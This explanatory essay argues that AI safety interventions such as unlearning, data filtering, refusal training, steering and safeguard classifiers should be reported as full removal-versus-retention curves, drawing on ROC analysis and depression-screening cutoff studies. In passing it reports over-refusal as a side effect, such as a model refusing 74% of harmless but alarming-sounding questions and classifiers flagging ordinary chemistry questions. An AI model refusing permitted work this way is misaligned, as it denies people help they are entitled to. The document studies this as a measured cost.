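# Reporting AI safety interventions as tradeoff curves instead of single operating points

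## What a safety intervention trades away, and what an operating point is

A safety intervention is a change to an AI model, its training data or its deployment, meant to reduce a harmful capability or behaviour. The aim is often to prevent misuse. A language model trained on a large part of the public internet learns some virology, chemistry and computer security, and a small fraction of that knowledge could help someone build a weapon or break into a network. Developers would like to remove only that fraction, but removing more of it usually damages more of the rest. Most methods let developers choose how far to go.

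Two quantities describe the result. Removal is how much of the unwanted capability or behaviour the intervention takes away. Retention is how much of the model's other capability remains. Researchers measure removal on a forget set, for instance exam questions about dangerous pathogens, and retention on a retain set, for instance questions about ordinary biology or history. (The same two names also cover the data on which some methods train.)

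### Why removal usually costs something

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to train models that know biology but not medicine. Medicine was a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, because they could not afford to train models large enough to show dangerous capabilities. They used a classifier to remove medical words and phrases from the training text, then trained models from scratch on what remained. Their largest models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Scores in the other sciences and in non-scientific subjects held up, but biology scores fell a little. Some loss in biology was probably unavoidable because the two subjects overlap. Both cover how a virus enters a cell, for example, and a model that never reads the medical account has one fewer place to learn it.

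Because of this shared knowledge, an intervention can damage subjects close to its target. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) built a filter against text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and found that when it was too aggressive, the main loss was ordinary chemistry and biology. The problem gets worse when the target is an ability rather than a body of facts. In *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) point out that a capability can arise from a combination of individually harmless pieces of knowledge, so there may be no separate dangerous piece to remove. Some knowledge is also dangerous or useful depending on who has it. For example, details of a software vulnerability are equally useful to an attacker and to the person repairing it.

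A second source of collateral damage is overlap in the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. If the same parameters support both unwanted and wanted knowledge, changing them to remove one disturbs the other. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) ran the first controlled test of this common intuition in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*. They trained six small language models on English Wikipedia. For a varying share of the training steps, from none to all, they steered what the model learned from biology articles into a small reserved group of parameters. The more steps they treated this way, the more separate biology was from other subjects in the model's internal representations. They then tried to remove biology from all six models, using the same data and the same three methods each time. At equal levels of forgetting, the best-separated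 models lost roughly a quarter as much other knowledge as the most entangled one under two of the methods. Under the third, the most entangled model lost only 1.3 times as much as the best-separated ones, and the error ranges overlapped. The altered training may have changed other things about the models too, but differences in data or removal method cannot explain the result.

A person or classifier also has to decide what counts as medicine, and the word "virus" can belong to medicine or computing depending on the sentence around it. The best classifier that Rathi and Radford built still disagreed with their reference labels about 11% of the time, and when they flipped further labels at random, even a small increase in errors made filtering noticeably less effective. A developer can compensate by filtering more aggressively, but this throws away more good text. The *International AI Safety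 Report 2026* (2026) lists filtering errors and the dependence of harm on context among the obstacles to cleaning large training sets. Filters that screen conversations also make mistakes. The one in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) wrongly flagged 1.50% of chemistry questions from a general-knowledge exam, but 26.05% from a much harder set. Larger classifiers generally made fewer such mistakes at the same level of protection, which suggests that part of the loss in usefulness comes from classification errors and would shrink with a better classifier.

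A safety intervention doesn't always sacrifice much useful capability. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed all viral proteins from the training data of models that predict protein sequences. At 650 million parameters, prediction error on viral proteins, measured in nats, rose by roughly 0.4. On non-viral proteins it changed by no more than 0.008 at any model size. Apparently, training on viral proteins does little to help such a model predict other proteins. The size of the tradeoff depends on how much the filtered domain has in common with the domain researchers want to preserve, and they have to measure it case by case.

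### The main interventions and their strength settings

Developers make an intervention stronger or weaker by varying a quantity called its strength setting, which takes a different form in each kind of intervention.

Pretraining data filtering comes earliest, before pretraining, the long first stage of training on a large body of text. A classifier scores each document or word fragment, and the developer removes those that score above a threshold. The threshold is the strength setting, and lowering it removes more text. Chen and colleagues trained models at several thresholds, and Rathi and Radford chose thresholds that removed between 3% and 50% of the text.

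Unlearning changes a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge while keeping the rest. Most methods do it by fine-tuning, which means further training on a smaller amount of data. The objective commonly has two parts, as in the method of Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk (2026), in *Forget What Comes Next*:

total loss = λ × (forget loss) + (retain loss)

Training reduces the total. The forget loss falls as the model unlearns the forget set, and the retain loss grows as its behaviour on the retain set drifts from the original. With λ = 0 the model stays as it was, and a larger λ gives forgetting more weight. The number of training steps or the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) can also serve as the strength setting. In *Mechanism-Guided Selective Unlearning for RLVR-Induced Reasoning* (2026), the model still solved 41 of 150 targeted mathematics problems after unlearning at the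 lowest of three learning rates, and 28 at the highest, which also did more damage elsewhere.

Refusal training leaves the model's knowledge in place and teaches it to decline certain requests. Its strength depends on how many passes the developer makes over the training examples and on their mix of harmful and harmless requests. Retention, which here means that the model still answers harmless questions, can collapse. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) trained a model to refuse requests for political manipulation, and its refusal rate on those requests rose from 9.47% to 84.75%. Its refusal rate on a test of safe questions with alarming wording also rose, from 2% to 74%.

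Activation steering changes a model's internal state while it runs, without altering its training data or parameters. At a chosen layer, the developer adds a fixed direction v to the state x, giving x + αv. The direction comes from comparing the model's states on examples with and without some behaviour, and the coefficient α sets the strength. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, tried nine values of α between −2 and 2, where the sign determines whether the behaviour increases or decreases. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) notes that too small a coefficient has little effect, too large a one degrades the model's performance, and in practice people choose α by ad hoc tuning. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found that steering models towards refusal increased refusals of both harmful and harmless prompts, with the widest gap between the two at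 intermediate strengths.

A safeguard classifier is a separate component that scores requests or replies and blocks those that score above a cutoff. The cutoff is the strength setting, and conventions for choosing it vary widely. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025) describes 0.5 as the usual default. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) adjusts its classifiers until they refuse 0.1% of a set of ordinary chatbot conversations. *Iris Content Guard* (2026) allows false alarms on up to 5% of safe items, and at that cutoff its classifier catches 78.6% of harmful requests.

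### Operating points, curves and dominance

An operating point is the pair of removal and retention values that an intervention reaches at one strength setting. *Can Agents Truly Forget?* (2026) gives one for each of three unlearning methods applied to the same eight-billion-parameter model. The scores run from 0 to 100 and measure how much the model's answers overlap with the correct ones. Before unlearning, the model scored about 50 on both sets.

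| Method | Removal: fall in forget-set score | Retention lost: fall in retain-set score |
|---|---|---|
| KL | 2.0 | none (a rise of 0.3) |
| GD | 6.3 | 1.5 |
| NPO | 22.9 | 15.8 |

One operating point dominates another if it is at least as good on every axis and better on at least one. Nobody who cares only about these two axes has a reason to pick a dominated point. A hypothetical fourth method that removed 5 points and lost 4 would be dominated by GD, which removes more and loses less. None of the three real methods dominates another, since each step down the table increases removal but reduces retention. The Pareto frontier is the set of points that no other available point dominates, so all three methods are on it.

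Varying the strength setting of a single method produces a series of operating points, which form its tradeoff curve. On a plot with removal on the horizontal axis and retention on the vertical, the untouched model is at the top left, with nothing removed and everything retained. As the strength increases, the point moves right and usually down. The ideal is the top right corner. The more steeply the curve falls, the more retention is lost for each extra bit of removal. If one method's curve is above another's for its whole length, that method is better at every level of removal. Rathi and Radford found this when they compared filtering word fragments with filtering whole documents. When two curves cross, the better method depends on how much removal the reader needs.

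The corner of the plot that represents the best result varies between papers, so it helps to check the axes first. It is the top left in one of the plots by Rathi and Radford, which has prediction error on both axes, and the bottom right for Chen and colleagues, who plot remaining weapons knowledge against usefulness.

A tradeoff curve also differs from a Pareto frontier, though the two are easy to confuse. The curve belongs to one method and may include settings that no one should use. Wybitul and colleagues stopped their unlearning runs soon after the model's error on biology passed that of a model trained without biology, because they considered anything further to be damage to the model rather than removal. The frontier consists of the best available tradeoffs, across settings or across methods. *Randomized Antipodal Search Done Right for Data Pareto Improvement of LLM Unlearning* (2026)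 places every unlearning method on a Pareto frontier, but a method that loses to a rival on both axes lies behind it. The paper usefully distinguishes moving along a frontier, where gains on one axis bring losses on the other, from shifting it outward, which in its case means choosing better data for the forget and retain sets.

### The same plot in medical testing

Doctors faced this problem long before AI developers did. A blood test returns a number, and the laboratory calls the patient ill if that number is above a cutoff. In *Translational biomarker discovery in clinical metabolomics*, Xia, Broadhurst and colleagues (2012) work through a hypothetical glucose test on 20 people, ten of them ill and ten healthy. With a cutoff of 7.82 millimoles per litre, and counting a reading at the cutoff as positive, the results fall into four cells.

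| | Ill | Healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Test positive (7.82 or more) | 9 true positives | 2 false positives |
| Test negative (below 7.82) | 1 false negative | 8 true negatives |

Sensitivity, or the true positive rate, is the share of ill people whom the test catches, here 9 of 10 (90%). Specificity is the share of healthy people whom it clears, here 8 of 10. The false positive rate is the share of healthy people whom it wrongly calls ill, here 2 of 10, and always equals one minus the specificity. Machine-learning papers call sensitivity "recall" and often pair it with precision, the share of positive calls that are correct, which is 9 of 11 in this table. A single accuracy figure can't replace either pair. As Xia and colleagues point out, if five people in a hundred are ill, a test that calls everyone healthy, and so catches no one, is still 95% accurate.

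Moving the cutoff changes the counts in the cells. At 7.29 the test catches all ten ill people and wrongly flags three healthy ones. At 18.48 it flags no healthy people but catches only five of the ill. At 9.22 it catches nine and flags one, so 9.22 dominates 7.82, which also catches nine but flags two. Plotting the true positive rate against the false positive rate for every possible cutoff gives the receiver operating characteristic curve, or ROC curve. The best possible point on the plot is the top left corner. Xia and colleagues want clinicians and health economists to have a say in choosing the cutoff, and they caution that the area under the whole curve can be the wrong summary when only part of the curve matters in practice.

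For a safeguard classifier, the ROC curve is already the tradeoff curve, with harmful requests in place of ill patients, the true positive rate as removal, and specificity as retention. Other interventions fit this comparison less closely. Lowering a classifier's cutoff can only add positive calls, so neither the true positive rate nor the false positive rate can fall, but nothing guarantees a similarly steady trend across separately trained models. In the experiments of Chen and colleagues, mathematics scores went up at some filtering thresholds and down at others, probably because of noise. Trying another classifier cutoff only requires reusing stored test results, while trying another filtering threshold requires pretraining another model.

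### Readers with different priorities

Choosing an operating point is also a value judgement, as the three unlearning methods in the earlier table show. If a reader counts one point of removal as worth w points of retention, and ranks the methods by w × removal minus retention lost, KL is best when w is below about 0.42, GD from there to about 0.86, and NPO above that. *Can Agents Truly Forget?* describes the GD result as a favourable balance, which it is for a reader whose w falls in the middle range. A developer about to publish a model's parameters, which can't be recalled once people download them, might set w well above 0.86, and a school that wants a reliable tutor might set it near zero.

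Authors cannot know every reader's w, and they have to stop their training runs somewhere. What should a paper show so that a reader who values removal and retention differently from its authors can still use the result?

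## What one chosen stopping point hides

Suppose that two papers each propose a way to remove the same dangerous knowledge from the same model. Paper A reports that its method removes 55% of the target capability at the cost of 3% of the model's other capability. Paper B reports 92% removed and 12% lost. Neither point dominates the other, so a reader can only ask which of the two bargains looks more attractive. (Both papers and all their numbers are invented, and later sections use them again.)

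Now suppose that both groups had run their methods at six strengths and published all the results.

| Retention lost | 0% | 1% | 3% | 6% | 12% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removed by method A | 0% | 30% | 55% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
| Removed by method B | 0% | 10% | 35% | 75% | 92% | 97% |

The two curves cross at a loss of about 5.4%, assuming straight lines between neighbouring points, and both A and B remove 67% there. A removes more below that loss, and B removes more above it. B is better for a developer who can give up 12% of retention, but A is better for one who can give up only 3%, because B removes just 35% at that loss.

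The table also shows how steep each curve is near the reported point. Pushing method A from a 3% loss to a 6% loss removes another 15 points, or 5 for each point of retention lost. Pushing method B from 12% to 25% removes another 5 points, or less than 0.4 for each point lost. Paper A therefore reports a point where further removal would still sacrifice little retention, while paper B reports one just before the sacrifice becomes much larger. A weaker setting of B would also have done nearly as well for many purposes, since it removes 75% at half the loss, but a reader who sees only the point at 12% can't know that.

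Reporting a single stopping point also makes it hard to tell a better method from a different position on the same curve. A third paper could present method A under a new name, with longer training, and report 70% removed at a 6% loss. This would look like a 15-point improvement over paper A's 55%, even though the method is the same.

Agreeing on a rule for choosing the point would not solve the problem. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026), which studies unlearning in models that handle both images and text, keeps the checkpoint with the largest difference between the average retain score and the average forget score. Under that rule, both invented papers would report results at a 12% loss, and B would appear to dominate A. The developer who can accept only a 3% loss would then choose B with some confidence, even though A is better at that loss.

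### Sharp turns and false improvements

Real curves can bend much more sharply than the invented ones. In *Distributional Unlearning*, Allouah, Guerraoui and Koyejo (2025) trained a classifier to detect toxic online comments, then tried to make it forget comments containing any of five common swear words. They deleted these comments from the training data in steps of 5%, retraining each time. Recall on such comments stayed near 0.88 until about 80% were gone, when it fell by nearly 20 percentage points under the best rule for choosing what to delete first. Performance on the other comments hardly changed up to 60% deletion and then declined gradually. An experiment that stopped at 60% would have suggested that deletion does almost nothing.

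Training settings can produce the same all-or-nothing pattern. In one test from *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, three of the four learning rates left accuracy on the forget set essentially unchanged after eight epochs (passes over the data). Shkabrii and colleagues also found ranges where a small change in a setting sharply changed the results, and added runs there.

Comparing methods at different points on their tradeoff curves seems to have misled algorithmic fairness researchers for years. A model that predicts people's income, for example, may make more errors for one racial group than for another, and narrowing this gap usually reduces accuracy. The simplest remedy is postprocessing, which leaves the trained model unchanged and gives each group its own cutoff. Hundreds of papers claimed to improve on it. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*,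 trained about 11,000 models to check these claims and found two common errors in the comparisons. Researchers typically ran postprocessing at the setting that closes the gap completely, while many of the rival methods only narrowed it, which requires giving up less accuracy. The rival methods also used different base models, so some of their apparent gains may have come from a more accurate starting point.

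Cruz and Hardt then traced the whole postprocessing curve, starting from their most accurate model. On each of five census datasets, the curve matched or beat all 1,000 models trained on that dataset. They studied only tabular data and note that exceptions are possible in theory, so the result does not carry over directly to language models. The errors in comparison could occur in any field that reports single operating points.

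### Nine unlearning methods with one point each

*Graph-Guided Selective Unlearning for Language Models* (Khan, Sarwar and colleagues, 2026) compares nine methods on GPT-2 Medium, a small and old language model. The data came from TOFU, a collection of questions and answers about fictitious authors. The paper's own method, GraphSU, acts on the examples a developer wants removed and on related examples from which the model could reconstruct the answer. Seed-Only is the same method without the related examples.

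Soft leakage measured removal as the share of probing questions to which the model still gives an answer close in meaning to the forgotten one. Perplexity on the retained answers measured retention, and it is higher the worse the model predicts them. Lower is better on both axes. A perfect predictor has a perplexity of 1, and a perplexity of 79 corresponds to guessing among 79 equally likely words at every step.

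| Method | Soft leakage | Retain perplexity | Dominated by another method? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 99.88% | 1.24 | no |
| SELU | 92.88% | 1.29 | no |
| AltPO | 97.50% | 1.58 | yes |
| Seed-Only | 93.25% | 2.61 | yes |
| GraphSU | 46.83% | 3.27 | no |
| NPO-TR | 91.50% | 4.79 | yes |
| GA | 97.13% | 24.91 | yes |
| GA+KL | 97.13% | 24.91 | yes |
| GRU | 38.13% | 79.11 | no |
| *Model before unlearning* | 91.25% | 4.30 | yes |

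Which method leaks least depends on how much perplexity the reader will accept. GraphSU leaks least under the cap of 10 that Khan and colleagues set. Without a cap, GRU does, but at a perplexity of 79.11 the model has become very bad at predicting the answers it was supposed to keep. With a cap of 3, SELU does, but it still leaks 92.88%.

Replacing the cap of 10 with any value between 3.27 and 79 would give the same winner in this table. Khan and colleagues call the cap a practical guardrail, not a universal cutoff, and they also list the frontier without it.

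The cap matters more in the other experiments. GraphSU normally uses a commercial model to extract facts from the training data. With a small local model instead, retain perplexity was 9.95, just under the cap, but it was 11.54, above the cap, on the retained examples most closely related to the forgotten ones.

On the larger Llama-3.2-3B, all nine methods had a perplexity below 2, so a cap of 10 excluded nothing. GraphSU cut leakage to 13.33%, while no other method got below 90%. But GraphSU also had the highest perplexity, at 1.96, and with a cap of 1.5, AltPO would have ranked first. Most readers would probably still prefer GraphSU, but they need both numbers to make that judgement.

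No choice of cap can show what happens between the GraphSU and GRU points. At a milder setting, GRU might leak 45% at a perplexity of 3, which would make it the better method, or it might leak 90%. The table has only one GRU point, from one training run, so a reader can't tell whether GRU is a poor method or a reasonable one run at too high a strength.

### Why "Pareto-optimal" says little about a single point

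DPO and SELU are both on the frontier, yet both leak more than the model did before any unlearning (bottom row of the table). The figures for the original model come from a separate comparison in the same paper, so small differences may not mean much, but DPO's excess is more than 8 points. Both methods are on the frontier only because of their low perplexity. Perplexity may have fallen below its original value because the unlearning runs also trained the model further on retained answers.

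When a report gives only one point per method, a method can easily reach the tradeoff frontier. One that barely changes the model is often there because few others retain as much capability, and one that badly damages the model can be there because no other removes as much of what was targeted.

Luck can be enough as well. Suppose that nine methods had random scores, independent on the two axes and without ties. Rank them by retention. The best one is certainly nondominated. The second is nondominated only if it beats the first on removal, which has a probability of 1/2. The third has to beat both of those above it, with a probability of 1/3, and so on down the list. The expected number of nondominated methods is therefore

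1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/9 ≈ 2.8

This sum is the ninth harmonic number, and harmonic numbers also appear in the proofs of *Smoothed Analysis of the Expected Number of Maximal Points in Two Dimensions* (2018). The nine methods of Khan and colleagues produced four nondominated points, not many more than expected by chance. The expected number is higher when methods that remove more tend to retain less, as they usually do.

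*Randomized Antipodal Search Done Right for Data Pareto Improvement of LLM Unlearning* compares six methods of selecting training data for unlearning in eight experiments, with one point per method in each. The paper's own method is Pareto-optimal in all eight, but random selection is also Pareto-optimal in five. In one of those five, random selection is on the frontier because it has the highest retain score, even though its forget score of 0.569 is about twice the 0.272 of the paper's method. More than half of the 48 points are Pareto-optimal, so the label on any one result is very weak evidence for a method. Being Pareto-optimal in all eight experiments is some evidence for the paper's method, because it would be unlikely by luck alone.

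Combining the axes into a single score doesn't fix this, because the choice of checkpoint comes first. Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025), in *OpenUnlearning*, gave each of eight methods 27 tuning trials and kept each method's checkpoint with the best combined score for forgetting and usefulness. They then ranked the same eight checkpoints with and without privacy in the score. SimNPO came first and GradDiff last when privacy counted, but GradDiff came first and SimNPO sixth when it didn't.

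The privacy score rewards a model for behaving as if it had never seen the data, and GradDiff's checkpoint had forgotten too aggressively to do so. The tuning did not account for privacy because measuring it requires a retrained model that developers would not normally have. A gentler GradDiff checkpoint might have ranked quite differently on privacy. Dorna and colleagues warn that the selection step can change rankings, and released their checkpoints so that others can try a different selection rule.

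### How much of the tradeoff belongs to the data

A paper can also report a gentle tradeoff because it tested an easy case. Allouah and colleagues analysed a simple case where the best possible tradeoff has an exact formula. The data to forget follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), p₁, and the data to keep follow another, p₂, with the same spread but a different mean. After unlearning, the model describes the data with a third normal distribution, p, which also has the same spread, so the only choice is its mean.

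Both axes are Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergences. KL(q‖p) is the average extra prediction error, in nats, from using p to predict data that come from q. Removal is α = KL(p₁‖p), which should be large, and the loss of retention is ε = KL(p₂‖p), which should be small.

For normal distributions with equal spread, the divergence is half the squared distance between the means, counted in standard deviations. Put the mean of p₁ at 0, the mean of p₂ at d and the mean of p at m, with m at least as large as d. Then

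α = m²/2 and ε = (m − d)²/2

Writing D for KL(p₁‖p₂), which is d²/2, and eliminating m gives the frontier:

ε = (√α − √D)², for α ≥ D

Removal up to D doesn't worsen the fit to the retained data, because p can equal p₂. Removing more than D requires moving p past p₂, away from the forgotten data, and p then fits the retained data less well. Suppose a developer wants a removal of 4.5 nats, which requires m = 3.

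| Distance between the means (d) | Removal at no cost (D) | Loss at a removal of 4.5 | Loss per additional nat at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.67 |
| 2 standard deviations | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| 3 standard deviations | 4.5 | 0 | 0 |

The method is optimal in all three rows, but the same removal causes a loss of 2 nats, half a nat or nothing, depending on how far apart the two kinds of data are. If one paper reported the first row and another the second, the second paper's method would seem four times as good, so we can't rank methods by comparing single points from different datasets. A whole curve from each dataset would at least show how much can be removed before the loss begins, and testing several methods on one dataset would show whether they all reach the same limit.

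The formula holds only when p must be a normal distribution with the same spread. Allouah and colleagues prove that a similar frontier holds for exponential families, a wider group of distributions. A language model is far more flexible, and nobody can calculate its limit, so researchers can only look for signs that one exists.

Shkabrii and colleagues ran seven methods at many settings on MUSE News, a test in which a model has to forget a set of BBC articles. With every method, the model lost at least a third of its usefulness before it answered questions about the articles as poorly as a model retrained without them. Because all seven failed in this way, the problem may not lie in any one method.

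The difficulty also depended on the measure. In the same runs, the paper's own method, PINT, matched the retrained model on a test of whether the model could still reproduce the articles word for word, while keeping 91% of the model's usefulness. An article's exact wording is probably easier to separate from the rest of what a model knows than the facts it reports are.

### The case for reporting one point

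The best argument for reporting a single point is that a company releases a model at one strength setting, so its users never encounter the others. Much of the curve may also be of no practical interest. When Dorna and colleagues tested how reliable different measures of forgetting are, they excluded models that had lost more than 20% of their usefulness because they considered such models unusable in practice.

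Choosing one point per method can also make a comparison fairer than running every method at the same setting. *ShadowBench* (2026) tried three unlearning methods at five learning rates for up to three epochs. For each method, it then kept one checkpoint that had stopped naming the forgotten person or thing and had not collapsed. It did this because methods respond very differently to the same learning rate. On one model, one of the three needed a fairly high rate to forget much, so a shared low rate would have made it look useless.

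Thorough testing also takes a long time. The full set of leakage probes used by Khan and colleagues takes more than an hour and at least 4,464 generated answers for each deletion request. Repeating that at 20 strengths would take most of a day for a single method, and it may be more useful to examine the model people will use closely than to test 20 unused ones superficially.

These are good reasons to test one point thoroughly, but they don't justify leaving out the others. Whoever releases the model must first choose how strongly to apply the intervention, and for that they need to know what the neighbouring settings would do. Researchers often have this information already. The search in *ShadowBench* covered up to 15 checkpoints per method, and the paper prints results for different configurations with the chosen ones in bold. *Neuralyzing the Trace* (2026) plots a curve for each method,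 averaged over five independent runs, with strengths that range from almost no change to a badly degraded model. A developer who will accept less damage than the researchers did can find a weaker setting on that plot.

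## What clinical diagnostics learned about choosing and reporting cutoffs

Medical researchers have measured what happens when authors choose one operating point and report only that one. Much of their evidence comes from depression screening. The Patient Health Questionnaire-9 (PHQ-9) has nine questions and gives a score from 0 to 27, with higher scores meaning more severe symptoms. A score of 10 or more usually counts as positive, and a clinician should then examine the person properly. To measure the questionnaire's accuracy, researchers give it to a group of people, interview them to establish who has major depression, and compare the results.

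Problems arise when researchers use the same participants to choose a cutoff and to measure its accuracy. They calculate the accuracy at many cutoffs, pick the one that looks best in their sample, and report the accuracy at that cutoff. *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool* (Levis, Bhandari and colleagues, 2024) cites a review of 172 screening studies, 76% of which found a best cutoff other than the standard one. In 40% of those, the researchers recommended their own cutoff for the population they had studied. The median study had only about 20 depressed participants.

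### The Youden index

Most of these authors take the best cutoff to be the one with the highest Youden index:

J = sensitivity + specificity − 1

Equivalently, J is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. A test that flags ill and healthy people equally often has a J of 0, and a perfect test has a J of 1. In Xia and colleagues' glucose example, J is 0.7 at a cutoff of 7.82 and 0.8 at 9.22.

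*Detecting Depression in Patients with Coronary Heart Disease* gives PHQ-9 results for 730 heart patients whom nobody had previously identified as depressed.

| Cutoff | Sensitivity | Specificity | Youden index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 or more | 93.8% | 80.7% | 0.74 |
| 8 or more | 93.8% | 83.8% | 0.78 |
| 9 or more | 87.5% | 86.7% | 0.74 |
| 10 or more | 84.4% | 89.8% | 0.74 |

The best of these four cutoffs is 8, but not by much. The percentages imply that 32 of the 730 patients were depressed, so each one accounts for about 3 percentage points of sensitivity. A cutoff of 8 catches 30 of them and a cutoff of 10 catches 27. If one depressed patient who scored 8 and the one who scored 9 had both scored 10 instead, a cutoff of 10 would have been best, with an index of 0.80, and the recommendation could have changed.

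The index also contains a value judgement, because it weights sensitivity and specificity equally even though healthy patients outnumbered depressed ones by about 22 to 1. Lowering the cutoff from 10 to 9 catches one more depressed patient, wrongly flags about 22 more healthy ones, and leaves J unchanged. Some clinics would accept that tradeoff and others wouldn't, depending on how they weigh the harm of a missed case against that of a false alarm.

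### How far a sample's favourite cutoff can be from the truth

To measure how badly this way of choosing cutoffs misleads, Levis and colleagues needed a known right answer. They combined data from 100 studies, with 44,503 participants and 4,541 cases of major depression, and treated the result as a complete population. In that population, the Youden index was highest at a cutoff of 8, where sensitivity was 80.4% and specificity 82.0%.

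(The 8 is not a recommendation for clinics. To get a single population, Levis and colleagues mixed studies with different kinds of diagnostic interview and dropped the statistical weights that a proper analysis would use. An earlier analysis of the same data supported the usual 10 where the researchers had used semistructured interviews, the more reliable comparison.)

They then drew 1,000 random samples from this population at each of four sizes and treated each one as a separate study with its own "best" cutoff. With 100 participants per study, that cutoff ranged from 2 to 21. It matched the correct value of 8 in only 17% of the studies and fell within one point of it in 45%. With 1,000 participants, the range narrowed to between 5 and 11. The cutoff was within one point of 8 in 79% of the studies, but exactly 8 in only 33%.

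The table gives the average error, in percentage points, in the accuracy these studies would have reported, compared with the true accuracy at 8. The third error column is the sum of the first two.

| Participants per study | Sensitivity, own best cutoff | Specificity, own best cutoff | Youden index, own best cutoff | Sensitivity, cutoff fixed at 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | +6.4 | +0.6 | +7.0 | −0.8 |
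| 200 | +4.9 | −0.3 | +4.6 | +0.2 |
| 500 | +2.2 | 0.0 | +2.2 | +0.1 |
| 1,000 | +1.8 | −0.6 | +1.2 | −0.1 |

The bias almost disappeared when every study used a cutoff of 8, fixed beforehand, even in studies with only 100 participants. Each small study was still imprecise, but the errors went in both directions and cancelled out across studies.

The reason is simple enough to write down. The index that a study measures at cutoff c is the true index J(c) plus a random error. At a cutoff fixed in advance, the errors average out to zero. A study that searches for the highest measured value tends to land on a cutoff where the error happened to be positive, so

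average of the highest measured J ≥ highest true J

The inequality holds for any sample size, and the gap shrinks as the errors shrink. The 7.0 points in the table understate the problem because they compare each study with the best cutoff in the population. A study that picks another cutoff, such as 14, exaggerates the accuracy of its own recommendation by more, because that cutoff's true index is lower than the best one's.

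The bias mostly affects sensitivity, partly because cases are scarce. In a sample of 100, about ten people are depressed, so each one changes the sensitivity by about ten percentage points, while each person without depression changes the specificity by about one. Another reason is that most people without depression scored low, so a study could often shift its cutoff and gain a good deal of sensitivity while losing little specificity.

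The average errors in specificity are small partly because errors in opposite directions cancel out. Studies that chose a cutoff of 5 or lower reported a specificity 16 or 17 points below the true value at a cutoff of 8, and those that chose 11 or higher reported one 9 to 11 points above it.

Chance alone produced all of this variation, since every sample came from the same population. Researchers who find an unusual best cutoff often conclude that their patients are different, and that elderly people or speakers of another language need their own cutoff. The best cutoffs in the 100 original studies ranged from 3 to 18. Some of that spread may reflect real differences between patients, but Levis and colleagues show that small samples could produce a similar spread without such differences.

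They tested only the Youden index, which is known to be unstable, and another rule might give somewhat different numbers. They advise researchers to plan for enough cases, distrust a cutoff from one small study, and report the accuracy at every cutoff. They also suggest statistical corrections such as bootstrapping, where researchers repeatedly resample their data to estimate how much their result overstates accuracy, but they think these methods need more testing in mental health screening.

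### Selective cutoff reporting

A meta-analysis, which pools many studies, can average out these errors only if the studies publish comparable results. Selective cutoff reporting, which means publishing accuracy only at the cutoffs that performed well in a sample, can make the pooled result biased, not just imprecise.

In *Selective Cutoff Reporting in Studies of Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, Levis, Benedetti and colleagues (2017) requested the raw data from the studies in a published meta-analysis of the PHQ-9. They obtained 13 of 16 datasets, covering 4,589 patients and 1,037 cases of depression. They pooled the sensitivity at each cutoff twice, once using only the studies that had published a result for that cutoff and once using all 13.

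| Cutoff | Studies that published a result | Sensitivity, published results | Sensitivity, all 13 studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4 | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| 8 | 4 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| 9 | 4 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 11 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| 11 | 5 | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| 12 | 6 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| 13 | 4 | 0.82 | 0.67 |

In the right-hand column, sensitivity falls steadily as the cutoff rises, because a stricter cutoff can only turn positive results into negative ones. In the published results, sensitivity rises from 0.78 to 0.92 between cutoffs of 9 and 11, which was possible only because different cutoffs were evaluated on different sets of patients. Researchers tended to publish the cutoffs that gave the best balance of sensitivity and specificity in their own sample. When the questionnaire missed many cases at the standard cutoff of 10, those were mainly lower cutoffs. When it caught nearly everyone at 10,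 they published results for 10 and above. The pooled figures for low cutoffs therefore came mostly from samples in which the test had low sensitivity, and those for high cutoffs from samples in which it was very sensitive.

Published results therefore understate sensitivity below the standard cutoff of 10 and overstate it above 10. They are nearly right at 10, which 11 of the 13 studies reported regardless of their own best cutoff. Specificity was off by at most one percentage point at every cutoff. These errors still moved the best pooled cutoff from 10 to 11.

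Choosing a separate cutoff for each study also makes the evidence look more consistent than it is. When Levis and colleagues pooled every study at its own best cutoff, the variance in sensitivity between studies fell by about two thirds, from 1.95 to 0.68. But those cutoffs ranged from 5 to 15, so a doctor with a completed questionnaire couldn't use the pooled result to choose a cutoff.

Some meta-analyses pool results measured at different cutoffs. *Validity of the Spanish-Language Patient Health Questionnaires 2 and 9* pools nine studies, eight of which chose their cutoffs from their own data. Its pooled sensitivity of 0.86 and specificity of 0.80 therefore don't describe any particular cutoff. The three studies with a cutoff of 10 or more had a lower pooled specificity than the six with a lower cutoff (0.75 against 0.82), although raising the cutoff in any one group of patients can only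 increase specificity or leave it unchanged. The alternative is to exclude studies. A meta-analysis of another depression scale had to exclude 16 of 41 otherwise suitable studies because they had reported only their own best cutoffs.

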